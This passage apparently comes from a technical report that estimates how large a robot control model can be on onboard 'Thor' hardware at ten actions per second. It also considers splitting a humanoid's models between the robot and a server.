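These figures suggest a rough ceiling of 10 billion parameters for a model running on board Thor if the robot has to react ten times a second. Thor could run the 9.1-billion-parameter version of π0 about 12 times a second if storing parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 made the model four times as fast and the software reached three-quarters of the calculated speed. By the same calculation, a version with 81 billion parameters would fit in memory and take about 0.8 seconds per run, which could be fast enough for slow work with long action chunks.

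The scaling exponents suggested that robot models might grow to between 20 and 290 billion parameters once data no longer limit their size. Models that large would be too slow on Thor for quick reactions, and the largest would not fit in its memory. Developers would have to distil them into smaller models, run them on a server or wait for faster memory.

None of this limits the size of the whole system. A humanoid could carry a small balance controller and a VLA with a few billion parameters, and get a new plan every few seconds from a trillion-parameter model on a server. The robot would hold less than 1% of the parameters it uses. Without a connection, it could still keep its balance and stop safely, but it might have no plan for what to do next.
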